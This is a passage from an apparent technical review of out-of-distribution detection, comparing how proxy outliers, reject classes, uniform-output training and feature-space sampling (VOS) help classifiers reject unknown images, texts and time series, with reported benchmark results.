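Liznerski and colleagues also tested how well a network could perform with a single well-chosen outlier. Their evolutionary search began with 64 random candidate images. For each, they trained a network from scratch with that image as its only outlier and measured the network's AUROC on the test set. The search kept the better candidates, replaced some with similar-looking images from the pool, and repeated this for 50 rounds. They ran the search separately for each normal class, then again to find the worst outliers.

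The best single outliers gave the hypersphere classifier an average AUROC of 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, about as good as 32 random ones. But the search chose them using the test unknowns, which a real user wouldn't have, and CSI does much better with no outliers. The worst single outliers gave the binary classifier an AUROC of 26.3% on ImageNet, far below chance, so relying on one random image is risky. These outliers often had colours similar to those of the normal class, which suggests that near proxies can be harmful when there are very few of them.

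Ruff and colleagues suggested that so few images can help because a photograph contains information at many scales, from overall colour to fine texture, so each outlier gives several examples of what isn't normal. To test this, they blurred 64 ImageNet outliers, and the AUROC fell steeply with even slight blurring. However, they didn't blur the normal images, so the network could have separated the two groups by sharpness alone, without learning anything about their content.

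Liznerski and colleagues avoided this shortcut by filtering the normal images, the outliers and the test images. In one experiment, they kept only 16 of the 1,024 frequency components in each colour channel of the CIFAR-10 images, leaving little more than blurry patches of colour. With the best single outlier, the hypersphere classifier still scored 77.5%. At least for a well-chosen outlier, coarse colour seems to provide most of the benefit.

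### Where a few outliers fail

More outliers were needed when the normal data was more varied. Liznerski and colleagues reversed the test, treating nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as unknown. Strong performance then required more outliers than with one normal class, on ImageNet as well. This reversed test is closer to open-set classification, where the known samples also come from several classes.

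In other cases, adding outliers hardly helped. In MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, the unknowns are defective objects such as damaged screws. With the entire ImageNet pool, the hypersphere classifier reached an AUROC of about 70% and the binary classifier 66%, while a specialised method reached about 99%. Random photographs of animals and vehicles contain little information about what a damaged screw looks like. The number of outliers also made little difference on textures.

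Pretraining can make outliers unnecessary on some of these tests. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to compare each test image with two descriptions, "a photo of a" followed by the normal class, and "a photo of something". Without further training, CLIP reached an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet, but only 59.0% on handwritten digits. Fine-tuning with outliers raised the result on digits to 96.0%. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's training data may include the classes that the test treats as unknown, but they point to an earlier analysis in which removing overlapping data hardly affected CLIP's performance.

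### Text, where more keeps helping

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of proxy texts from 0 to 10,000, alongside 100,000 known texts. In its main test, the known texts are BBC news articles, and the detector has to flag any other text given to a summarising model. Such models can fail badly on unfamiliar input; for example, one trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

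A language model represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Many detectors average these vectors first, which can hide what makes a text unusual. Suppose every known text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while every unknown text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the detector can't distinguish the two kinds of text.

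AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted averages. Each uses a learned direction w and gives more weight to tokens that point along it. In the example, a w of (1, 1) gives most of the weight to the known text's first token but weights the unknown text's two tokens equally. The detector then measures the difference, along each w, between the text's weighted average and the corresponding value for the known texts as a whole. The sum of the squared differences is d².

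Training without proxies makes d² small for known texts. When proxies are added, training uses the same loss as the hypersphere classifier, with exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is known. The language model stays frozen, so the proxies can't make its summaries or translations worse.

The table gives the percentage of unknown texts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of known ones. For summarising, the proxies are 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. For English-to-French translation, they are 100,000 texts from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages.

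| Task | Unknown texts | No proxies | With proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 12.9 | 0.05 |
| Summarising | Newsroom articles | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Summarising | Reddit posts | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Summarising | Casual chats | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Translation | Koran | 91.1 | 11.6 |
| Translation | Subtitles | 66.4 | 29.3 |
| Translation | Law | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Translation | Medical | 61.6 | 79.8 |

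For summarising, the average fell from 4.67% to 0.11%, and AUROC improved further with each increase in the number of proxies. The results without proxies still depend on them slightly, because Hofmann and colleagues used some proxies to choose the method's settings.

Legal and medical texts became harder to detect with 100,000 proxies. This may be because they resemble the known training text more than they resemble ParaCrawl, so learning to separate those two sources makes them look more familiar to the detector. Hofmann and colleagues warn that a detector may learn the wrong boundary if its proxies differ from the unknown texts it later receives.

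### Time series with proxies of the wrong kind

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) includes this mismatch in its benchmark, which uses 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart recordings, body movements and sound. Each dataset in turn supplies the known classes. Datasets of the same type count as near unknowns and the rest as far unknowns. When the test uses near unknowns, all proxies come from the far group, and vice versa. A heart-recording classifier tested on rejecting other heart recordings might therefore train with sound and movement data as proxies.

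Their method, HyperTF, processes each series both as values over time and as frequencies, and places known samples near a learned point for their class. It trains the network to represent two altered copies of each proxy as more similar to each other than to other proxies or known samples. The table gives the percentage of unknowns accepted when 95% of known samples are accepted. UCR contains single-channel series, and UEA contains multichannel series. The last column adds MixOE, which blends proxies with known samples.

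| Collection and unknowns | Source of proxies | No proxies | Proxies | Proxies with MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR, near | Far group | 12.91 | 12.56 | 12.54 |
| UCR, far | Near group | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| UEA, near | Far group | 6.05 | 4.94 | 4.88 |
| UEA, far | Near group | 3.30 | 4.21 | 3.03 |

Most of the gains are small, and on UEA's far unknowns the proxies made results worse until MixOE made them more varied. The near group is the smaller pool, and Lunardi and colleagues attribute the benefit of MixOE to that pool's limited coverage. They note that the benchmark could be used to study pool size, but they don't vary the size while keeping the kind of proxy the same, so the harm on UEA could come from having too few proxies or the wrong kind.

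This benchmark does have several known classes, and the F1 score for classifying them fell from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA. The UCR drop of 3.4 percentage points is large compared with the reduction in accepted unknowns, which was at most 0.4 points.

Ordinary Outlier Exposure did far worse. With MSP as the score, it accepted 72.6% of near unknowns on UCR and 76.1% on UEA, while an ordinary classifier trained without proxies accepted 67.0% and 62.5%.

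### Why the numbers differ so much

The figures of 64 images and 10,000 texts differ partly because they reflect different standards for what counts as enough. On ImageNet, 256 outliers were enough to pass CSI's 91.6%, but using the full pool raised the result to 97.7%. For summarisation, AP-OOD had an AUROC of 98.9% without any proxies. Adding 10,000 proxies raised it only to 99.9%, but cut the number of unknowns accepted at the 95% threshold to about one fortieth.

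The two sets of experiments also differ in the share of proxies. Ruff and colleagues kept it at one half, so even a few proxies strongly influenced training. AP-OOD's loss takes one average over all texts, so the share grows with the number of proxies. Beside 100,000 known texts, eight proxies make up 0.008% of the total and 10,000 make up 9%. The loss weight, which Hofmann and colleagues chose from 0.1, 1 and 10, can offset only part of this difference. Some of the improvement from adding texts may therefore come from the larger share. Repeating eight texts until they filled half of each batch would help separate the effect of the share from that of the number of different texts.

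The number of proxies needed also depends on how hard the unknowns are to detect. Eight proxy texts were enough for near-perfect detection of Reddit posts and chats, which are very different from BBC articles. Larger numbers helped with articles from other news publishers, which are closer to the known data. For legal texts, even 100,000 proxies didn't help. This is consistent with the bound behind DAL, where adding proxies can't close the gap between the proxies and the unknowns.

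### Known classes hidden in the pool

A person can look through a pool of 256 images and remove unsuitable ones. Liznerski and colleagues mention this kind of controlled selection as a benefit of needing few outliers. Nobody can do this for millions of web images, and a large pool of miscellaneous photographs will almost certainly include some dogs.

The contamination rate, c, is the fraction of the pool that belongs to known classes. If the dogs in the pool look like those in the training set, the pool's density at an input is

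q = cp + (1 − c)u

where p is the density of known samples and u the density of the genuine outliers. In the ideal solution for a reject class, contamination doesn't change how the reject output ranks inputs, as long as c is below 1. An input with a higher u relative to p still gets a higher reject output.

However, contamination shrinks the differences between the outputs. Suppose half the training samples come from the pool. With a clean pool, a dog photograph unlike any outlier has an ideal reject output of 0, while an image equally common among dogs and outliers has 0.50. At a contamination rate of 90%, these values become 0.47 and 0.50, so a small estimation error can reverse their order. A classifier that picks its largest output would also reject the dog photograph if its most likely breed had a probability below 90%.

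### WOODS: learning from a mixture

A rate of 90% is realistic for inputs that a classifier collects in use, since most of them may belong to known classes. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) introduced WOODS, a method for learning from such unlabelled mixtures. The paper describes each mixture by π, the fraction of unknowns, which equals 1 − c.

WOODS trains a classifier and a detector together. According to *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant images, WOODS trains the detector to accept as few samples from the mixture as possible, subject to two constraints. The detector may reject only a limited fraction of the labelled known samples, and the classifier must stay sufficiently accurate on them.

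These constraints let the method work without knowing which samples in the mixture are unknown. Suppose π is 0.1 and the detector must accept at least 95% of known samples. If it accepts exactly 95% of them and every unknown, it accepts 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 100% = 95.5% of the mixture. If it instead rejects every unknown, it accepts 85.5%. It can't reject any more known samples without violating the constraint, so it can lower the share of the mixture it accepts only by rejecting more unknowns.

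Closed-set accuracy thus becomes an explicit requirement. In Outlier Exposure, a fixed λ balances the two losses, and the user finds out afterwards how much accuracy was lost. Outlier Exposure also trains every known sample in the mixture towards uniform outputs, as if it were an outlier. On the same data with π at 0.1, WOODS had an FPR95 7.36 percentage points lower than Outlier Exposure, and a separate check confirmed that WOODS satisfied its constraints.

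The pool also contains the kinds of unknown that the system already receives, so these samples are well matched to what is likely to come next. But detecting those same kinds better isn't transfer to new classes.

The constraints protect only inputs that resemble the labelled samples. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) tested WOODS with a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits, digits with corruptions such as noise, and pictures of clothing. The classifier correctly identified 97.9% of the ordinary digits but only 88.1% of the corrupted ones. An ordinary classifier also loses accuracy on corrupted digits, so WOODS may not cause the whole gap. But a corrupted digit still belongs to a known class, and the method doesn't prevent the detector from rejecting it.

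### SCOOD: finding the known samples and using them

Known samples in a pool of proxies can also be useful, because they discourage a network from using the style of each collection to separate known samples from proxies. For example, dogs from the proxies' collection would train the network not to rely on style, provided that they are treated as dogs during training.

In the semantically coherent OOD detection (SCOOD) benchmark, the training data consists of labelled known samples and an unlabelled pool of samples from both known and unknown classes. The network must classify known samples and reject unknown ones, including those from classes absent from the pool.

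Earlier methods for SCOOD sort the pool by clustering all training samples by their features in each epoch. If labelled huskies make up more than a set fraction of a cluster, every unlabelled image in it is treated as a husky in training. All images left over become proxies. Early in training the features are poor, so many images end up in the wrong group. Training on these mistakes makes the features worse, causing more mistakes in the next epoch.

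*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a method, PSA, that leaves uncertain images out. It scores each image by

s = log Σ exp(logit_k)

which is high when at least one known class has a high logit. After a warm-up period, PSA sets two thresholds at chosen percentiles of the scores of the labelled samples. An unlabelled image above the upper threshold joins the training set of its most probable class. An image below the lower threshold becomes a proxy for uniform-output training. PSA discards everything in between for that epoch, then sorts the pool again in the next.

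An invented example shows why discarding helps. A pool has 300 dogs and 700 other images, so its contamination rate is 30%. The thresholds are at the 10th and 60th percentiles, and the unlabelled dogs score like the labelled ones.

| Assignment | Dogs | Other images | Share of wrong assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | 120 | 14 | 10% |
| Discarded | 150 | 126 | – |
| Proxy | 30 | 560 | 5% |

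With only the upper threshold, all 866 images below it would become proxies, and 180 of them would be dogs, a contamination rate of 21%. PSA reduces this to 5% by leaving out 276 images, a small loss if the pool is large. In practice, unlabelled dogs will probably score somewhat lower than the labelled dogs the network has trained on, so more of them would end up among the proxies.

PSA adds a loss that pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. The loss treats all selected proxies as one class, so Dhamija and colleagues' objection to the reject class also applies, because images of a teapot and a wolf have to end up close together. Finally, PSA retrains the network on the labelled samples and the last selection from the pool, because in the early epochs it finds few of the known samples hidden in the pool. It outperformed the clustering methods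 on two SCOOD benchmarks.

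## Held-out classes as negatives: digits, ImageNet, faces and plant disease

Held-out classes already have labels, so unlike images from an unlabelled pool, they don't need sorting before they can serve as proxies. The labels also let a researcher choose exactly which classes the network trains on and how closely they resemble the known ones.

### Digits, with letters as proxies

Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network to classify the ten handwritten digits of MNIST, using handwritten letters as proxies for unknown classes. They compared a reject class with two losses of their own. The entropic open-set loss trains the network to give uniform outputs on the proxies, and the Objectosphere loss adds a term that controls the length of the network's feature vectors.

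This term builds on a pattern seen in networks trained without proxies, where unknown images tend to have shorter feature vectors than known ones. A feature vector is the network's representation of an image just before the last layer. In this experiment, the average length was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unknown images. The last layer multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class to get the logits. If it adds no constants, a vector of zeros gives ten logits of zero, and so a probability of 10% for every digit.

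Uniform-output training therefore tends to shorten the vectors of proxies, but it doesn't have to. A long vector also produces equal logits if it points in a direction that the class weights ignore, and a small change to such an input could make the network confident. Objectosphere rules this out by adding one of two penalties, multiplied by a chosen weight:

- for a known sample, max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
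- for a proxy, ‖F‖²

Here ‖F‖ is the length of the feature vector, and ξ is the minimum length wanted for known samples. With ξ = 10, a digit whose feature vector has length 7 adds 9 to the penalty, a digit whose vector has length 12 adds nothing, and a letter whose vector has length 3 adds 9.

Uniform outputs alone raised the ratio between the average lengths for digits and unknowns from about 3 to 33, and Objectosphere raised it slightly further, to 35.

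The table gives the percentage of known samples that each network accepted and classified correctly when it accepted 1% of the unknowns. In the two right-hand columns, the known classes are those of CIFAR-10 and the proxies are half of the CIFAR-100 superclasses. The scaled version of Objectosphere multiplies the class probability by the length of the feature vector.

| Training | Devanagari characters | Printed letters | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | Other half of CIFAR-100 |
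|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxies | 7.8 | 49.5 | 92.9 | 46.0 | 23.4 |
| Reject class | 75.3 | 90.7 | 97.3 | 48.0 | 34.3 |
| Uniform outputs | 95.8 | 95.2 | 98.0 | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| Objectosphere | 96.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 50.7 | 36.0 |
| Objectosphere, scaled | – | – | – | 54.5 | 43.3 |

The result on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, is a clear case of transfer because none of its characters were among the proxies. The printed letters are a weaker test because the network had trained on handwritten letters. The gains were much smaller with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Training the network to give uniform outputs on proxies made it slightly worse at rejecting house numbers than training it without proxies.

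Objectosphere has two extra settings to choose. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the proxy classes and testing on the other half, which measures transfer without using the test unknowns.

They also tried CIFAR photographs as proxies for the digit network. Training with photographs didn't make the network more robust to handwritten letters, although training with letters protected it against photographs. They give no figures for the network trained with photographs, but the explanation is plausible. A network can distinguish a colour photograph from white strokes on a black background without using the shape of the strokes, so it learns nothing that helps it with letters.

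Distant proxies did help Hendrycks and colleagues' house-number classifier reject letters. But the house-number images were also photographs, so the classifier couldn't use the same shortcut, and its proxies were far more varied.

### Three ways to divide ImageNet

To account for the failure of distant proxies, Palechor and colleagues divided ImageNet so that the proxy classes were close to the known ones, or at least between the known and the unknown. They judged closeness with WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings in which each breed falls under "dog" and "dog" falls under "animal". They acknowledge that classes with similar meanings may not look alike.

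| Test | Known classes | Proxy classes | Unknown classes | Share of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs (P1) | 116 dog breeds | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals | 37% |
| Hunting dogs (P2) | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals | 52% |
| Mixed (P3) | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 of the same kinds | 164 of the same kinds | 39% |

In the dog test, the proxies range from wolves and foxes to zebras and gorillas. The unknowns include bagels, fire engines and violins, which are clearly far unknowns.

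The proxies in the hunting-dog test are very close to the known classes because both come from the same group of breeds. The unknowns are more distant, but most have four legs and fur, and they include eight toy dog breeds, such as the Chihuahua.

The mixed test draws known, proxy and unknown classes from the same parts of the hierarchy, so many of the unknowns are near the known classes. For example, the Chihuahua is a known class, the Japanese spaniel is a proxy and the Pekinese is an unknown.

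Shen and colleagues' smaller ImageNet test took its unknowns from other collections, so it couldn't measure transfer of this kind.

### Proxy classes and new classes

Palechor and colleagues trained some networks without proxies, some with a reject class and others with uniform outputs. In 2024, Bisgin and colleagues, from the same group, published a larger evaluation on the same three tests. The table gives their results using the highest known-class probability as the score. "Correct at 10%" is the percentage of known samples that the network accepts and names correctly when it accepts 10% of the unknowns.

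| Test | Training | Proxy classes: AUROC | Proxy classes: correct at 10% | Unknown classes: AUROC | Unknown classes: correct at 1% | Unknown classes: correct at 10% | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | No proxies | 78.1 | 44.1 | 88.1 | 31.9 | 55.0 | 67.8 |
| Dogs | Reject class | 95.7 | 61.9 | 88.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 66.6 |
| Dogs | Uniform outputs | 99.3 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 40.8 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
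| Hunting dogs | No proxies | 70.2 | 33.9 | 77.3 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 68.3 |
| Hunting dogs | Reject class | 86.5 | 46.8 | 76.2 | 14.7 | 39.7 | 65.6 |
| Hunting dogs | Uniform outputs | 91.8 | 60.6 | 81.8 | 23.1 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| Mixed | No proxies | 73.6 | 43.3 | 80.1 | – | 54.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | Reject class | 83.9 | 55.8 | 81.0 | 24.1 | 54.9 | 77.5 |
| Mixed | Uniform outputs | 91.2 | 65.6 | 83.4 | 29.4 | 56.8 | 76.3 |

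The dash means that no threshold could accept as few as 1% of the unknowns, because the network gave more than 1% of them a probability that rounded to 1 at the computer's precision.

Both methods help a lot on new photographs of the proxy classes. With uniform outputs, the dog classifier can reject 90% of the other animals while losing almost none of the dogs it would otherwise classify correctly.

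Much less of this gain carries over to new classes. At the 10% setting, uniform outputs gained 24 percentage points on the proxy classes of the dog test and 12 on its unknowns, so about half the gain transferred. The gains were 27 and 4 points in the hunting-dog test, and 22 and 3 in the mixed test. On the dog test's unknowns, the reject class did no better than training without proxies, and it did worse on the hunting-dog test's unknowns. Koch and colleagues found a similar gap between proxy classes and new ones.

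Even the small gains on near unknowns are uncertain. The 2022 and 2024 papers describe the same architecture and training schedule, but the reject-class network for hunting dogs scored 33.9% at the 10% setting in the first paper and 39.7% in the second. If training runs can differ this much, a gain of three or four points from a single network is weak evidence of improvement. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tried reasonably improved on MSP when the unknowns resembled the known classes.

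Proxies helped the dog classifier most, even though they looked nothing like the bagels and violins it had to reject. Perhaps they helped because they resembled dogs. To tell a husky from a wolf, the network needs features that respond to little besides dogs, and a violin won't activate those features either. Training with letters helped the digit network reject photographs in the same way. Lee and colleagues had hoped for the same effect from their generated samples.

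The three tests can't show how the share of proxies affects the results, because the classes change along with the share. The hunting-dog test has the largest share and the largest loss of accuracy from uniform outputs, 1.9 points, but its proxies also look most like the known classes. Class weights also complicate the comparison between methods. They sharply cut the reject class's effective share to 3.2% in the hunting-dog test and 0.7% in the mixed-class test, as they did in the dog test. Palechor and colleagues suspect that the weighting was too drastic. Bisgin and colleagues think that without weighting, the reject class would have dominated the known classes, and they propose trying intermediate weights.

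### Stopping early instead of training on proxies

Proxies can also be useful outside training. Palechor and colleagues devised a measure of how confidently a network identifies known samples and how little confidence it has on proxies, and calculated it on validation images after every epoch. For the dog classifier trained without proxies, the measure was best at epoch 20 of 120.

With 1% of unknowns accepted, stopping there raised the plain network's correct classification rate from 32.6% to 54.3%. The network with uniform outputs, also stopped at its best epoch, reached 53.5%. The plain network's closed-set accuracy fell only from 67.8% to 66.7%. For these far unknowns, using the proxies to decide when to stop worked about as well as training on them.

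In the other two tests, the plain network did worse at the 10% setting when its training stopped early. Palechor and colleagues advise against using their measure for classifiers trained without proxies, because training stops before these networks have learned to classify well.

### Faces on a watchlist

A watchlist system has to recognise a few enrolled people and ignore everyone else. In *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023) left a large pretrained face network unchanged and trained a small adapter network on its features. The system compares the adapter's output for a new face with the average output for each enrolled person, and raises an alarm if the best match is close enough.

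The Maximal Entropy loss trains the classifier to give uniform outputs for proxies and makes the task harder for known faces. During training, it subtracts 0.4 from the correct person's logit, so that logit must initially exceed the others by a wider margin.

They tested the system on three collections:

- Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 602 known people, 1,070 people as proxies and 4,096 unknown people.
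- UCCS, photographs of students on a campus, with 1,085 known people and about 20 photographs of each. The proxies are other faces from the same campus.
- IJB-C, which has two separate groups of enrolled people. Group A was known and group B unknown, and the proxies were the more than 13,000 photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild.

The table gives the percentage of known faces correctly identified when the system wrongly matches 1% of unknown faces. All rows use features from ArcFace, the strongest of the three pretrained networks in the study.

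| Method | Labeled Faces in the Wild | UCCS | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features, no adapter | 99.5 | 70.1 | 77.2 |
| Adapter, no proxies | 82.3 | 66.0 | 44.9 |
| Adapter, reject class | 89.3 | 67.1 | 38.8 |
| Adapter, uniform outputs | 98.5 | 71.3 | 69.2 |
| Adapter, Objectosphere | 98.9 | 72.4 | 54.0 |
| Adapter, Maximal Entropy | 99.0 | 73.3 | 70.6 |

On IJB-C, proxies from a different distribution than the known faces improved the adapter. Compared with training it without proxies, uniform outputs raised correct identifications from 44.9% to 69.2% and closed-set accuracy from 67.0% to 85.5%. Vareto and colleagues conclude that the proxies didn't help, because using no adapter worked better still. The comparison with no adapter is the right one for someone choosing a system. They think the adapter adjusted too closely to the good-quality photographs of the enrolled people and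 then rejected many of the blurry video frames in the test.

On UCCS, where the proxies came from the same cameras as the known faces, the adapter did beat the original features. The unknown faces in UCCS have no identity labels, so some students may appear in both the proxies and the test set.

Vareto and colleagues also tried replacing the foreign proxies for IJB-C with group B. The adapter now outperformed the original features at strict thresholds, and with ArcFace it gave their best results on IJB-C. However, the people in group B are also the unknowns in the standard test, so the network had probably trained on other photographs of the people it had to reject. Because the experiment changed both the source of the proxies and their overlap with the test unknowns, its gain is not clear evidence of transfer. Vareto and colleagues say the experiment departs from the official protocol and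 describe it as a reference point for the best achievable result. They add that it would suit a company that wants to recognise its premium clients and already has photographs of its ordinary ones.

The cleanest evidence of transfer to new people comes from Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the proxies and the unknowns are different people from the same collection. With uniform outputs, proxies raised the adapter's result from 82.3% to 98.5%. The system still did slightly better without the adapter, because three photographs per person were too few to improve on the original features.

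### Diseased leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (May 2026) is one of the few studies to compare a reject class with Outlier Exposure outside the usual benchmarks. Its classifier, trained on 8,527 images, sorts photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The proxies are 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify them. They are collected proxies rather than held-out plant diseases.

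The table gives AUROC for three sets of unknowns and accuracy averaged over the five known classes. WOODS trained on an unlabelled mixture of about equal numbers of leaves and proxies.

| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no proxies | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 93.4 |
| Separate outputs, no proxies | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 94.2 |
| Separate outputs, reject class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.4 |
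| Outlier Exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| WOODS | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 91.6 |

The reject class performs almost perfectly, though it did poorly on ImageNet and faces. The paper treats this result as an upper bound because the method uses labelled outliers, but Outlier Exposure trained on the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers.

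The two networks differed in other ways. The reject-class network started from general ImageNet weights and had a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so its probabilities didn't have to sum to one. Outlier Exposure fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier, with softmax outputs, at a much lower learning rate. Separate outputs alone raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4% without any proxies. It is therefore unclear how much of the lead comes from the reject class.

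The study also did not measure which test unknowns resembled the proxies. It says only that the test sets and the proxies are disjoint. It calls flowers "near" because they look somewhat like leaves, not because they look like ImageNet-O images. All three test sets are arguably closer to a varied collection of photographs than to close-ups of apple leaves, and a reject output is good at detecting such unknowns. A harder test would have used an apple disease the classifier had never seen. The original dataset has several rarer classes that could have been used for this, but the study left them out.

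Training with proxies was also less stable on this dataset than on larger ones. Hendrycks and colleagues got their best results by including proxies from the start, but with about 10,000 leaf images this didn't converge reliably. When the loss weight and the learning rate were both too high, the network gave nearly uniform outputs for leaves as well as proxies. WOODS at first lost 20% of its validation accuracy, until the author changed several settings and capped one of the penalties.

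### Does a better classifier do the same job?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, argue that much of the reported progress in rejecting unknowns comes from better closed-set classifiers. They trained three methods on the standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC. They then trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied image alterations and slightly softened labels. They also replaced MSP with the highest logit, which reflects the overall size of the logits.

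For a fair comparison, they retrained Neal and colleagues' counterfactual-image method with similar improvements. The table gives AUROC.

| Method, with improved training | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 98.5 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 62.6 |
| No proxies, MSP | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| No proxies, highest logit | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 83.0 |

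Counterfactual images beat MSP on all four datasets in the original comparison, but lost to it on all four with better training. This is strong evidence against that kind of generated proxy, but weaker evidence about real ones, because Vaze and colleagues compared only methods that use no extra data.

Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC is arithmetic. According to the review *Open-world machine learning* (2024), Cen and colleagues found that classifiers are about as uncertain about known samples they misclassify as they are about unknowns. Suppose a correctly classified sample gets a higher confidence score than a random unknown 90% of the time, and a misclassified one 50% of the time. A classifier with 70% accuracy then has an AUROC of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78%. At 90% accuracy the AUROC is 86%, even though the network treats unknowns exactly as before.

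Vaze and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on calibration. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training gives probabilities that match how often the classifier is right, so a better classifier's probabilities should reflect its uncertainty more accurately. But this applies only to samples from the known classes.

The correlation of 0.95 is also less impressive than it sounds, because it pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and their unknowns are easy to reject, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. The ImageNet divisions don't follow this pattern. The mixed test has the highest closed-set accuracy without proxies, 77.7%, but a lower AUROC on unknowns than the dog test, where accuracy is 67.8%.

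Comparing networks on the same data is more informative. For a range of architectures trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Vaze and colleagues measured how closely accuracy on those classes correlated with detection of unknown ones. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the training classes and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, both correlations were at least 0.99.

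Later results are mixed. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested six classifiers that match photographs to written class names. The most accurate had an AUROC of 83.9% and the least accurate 79.7%. The arithmetic above can't explain this difference, because the study counts only correctly named photographs as known samples. The link was not clear for object detectors. The detector with the best detection score was the worst at separating correct detections from unknown objects.

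*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports accuracies of only 55% to 74% on brain recordings and an AUROC of 55.1% under MSP. It attributes the limited detection to the classifier's moderate accuracy, which fits the argument, but it doesn't test a stronger classifier. Wang, Vaze and Han, two of whom had worked on the 2021 paper, found that accuracy and OOD detection rise together on small datasets but move in opposite directions on large ones.

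The three ImageNet divisions allow a direct comparison with real proxies. In the dog test, the plain network and the one with uniform outputs have nearly the same accuracy, 67.8% and 68.4%, but at the 10% setting they classify 55.0% and 66.7% of the dogs correctly. The choice of score can account for this gap, which is too large to come from the difference in accuracy. The plain network reaches 65.6% when scored by the highest logit instead of MSP. In the hunting-dog test, it gets 50.1% with the highest logit, compared with 47.6% for the network with uniform outputs and MSP.

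On the mixed test, however, the plain network classifies fewer known samples correctly than the network trained for uniform outputs, although their AUROCs on the unknowns are almost equal (83.6% using the highest logit without proxies, and 83.4% for uniform outputs with MSP). With 1% of the unknowns accepted, the plain network classifies 21.1% of known samples correctly, compared with 29.4% for uniform outputs. With 10% accepted, the figures are 51.9% and 56.8%. Bisgin and colleagues use such cases to argue that AUROC has made the highest logit look better than it is. For near unknowns and a strict threshold, real proxies may still bring a benefit that neither a better score nor higher accuracy provides.

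## Outliers sampled in a network's feature space

Real outlier data can be costly and sometimes infeasible to obtain, according to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025). Several methods therefore make proxies from the network's internal feature values instead of using outlier images.

A CIFAR photograph consists of 3,072 colour values. One network common in these experiments reduces them to a feature vector of 128 numbers, so each photograph becomes a point in a 128-dimensional space, and photographs of the same class form a cluster. A stand-in sample can be any other point in this space. It doesn't need to correspond to an image, because the network's last layer can compute logits from any 128 numbers.

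### VOS: keeping the least likely samples

In *VOS* (short for virtual outlier synthesis), Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) fit a Gaussian distribution to each cluster and take proxies from its outskirts. Each training step works as follows:

1. Store recent feature vectors h(x) for each known class, up to 1,000 per class. Compute the mean μ_k of each class and one covariance matrix S for all classes, which is the average of (h(x) − μ_k)(h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ.
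2. Draw 10,000 points for each class from the Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance S.
3. Keep the t points with the lowest density and discard the rest. These are the points v with the largest d² = (v − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ_k). The quantity d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the cluster's spread in each direction.
4. Compute the logits of the remaining points and train the network to separate them from known samples.

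The last step uses the energy, E = −log Σ exp(logit_k), which is PSA's score with its sign reversed, so it should be low for known samples. A small extra network φ turns it into a probability that the input is known:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

The loss is −log p for a known sample and −log(1 − p) for an outlier. VOS averages the loss separately over known samples and outliers, multiplies the sum of the two averages by a weight λ of 0.1, and adds the result to the ordinary classification loss. At test time, p is the detection score.

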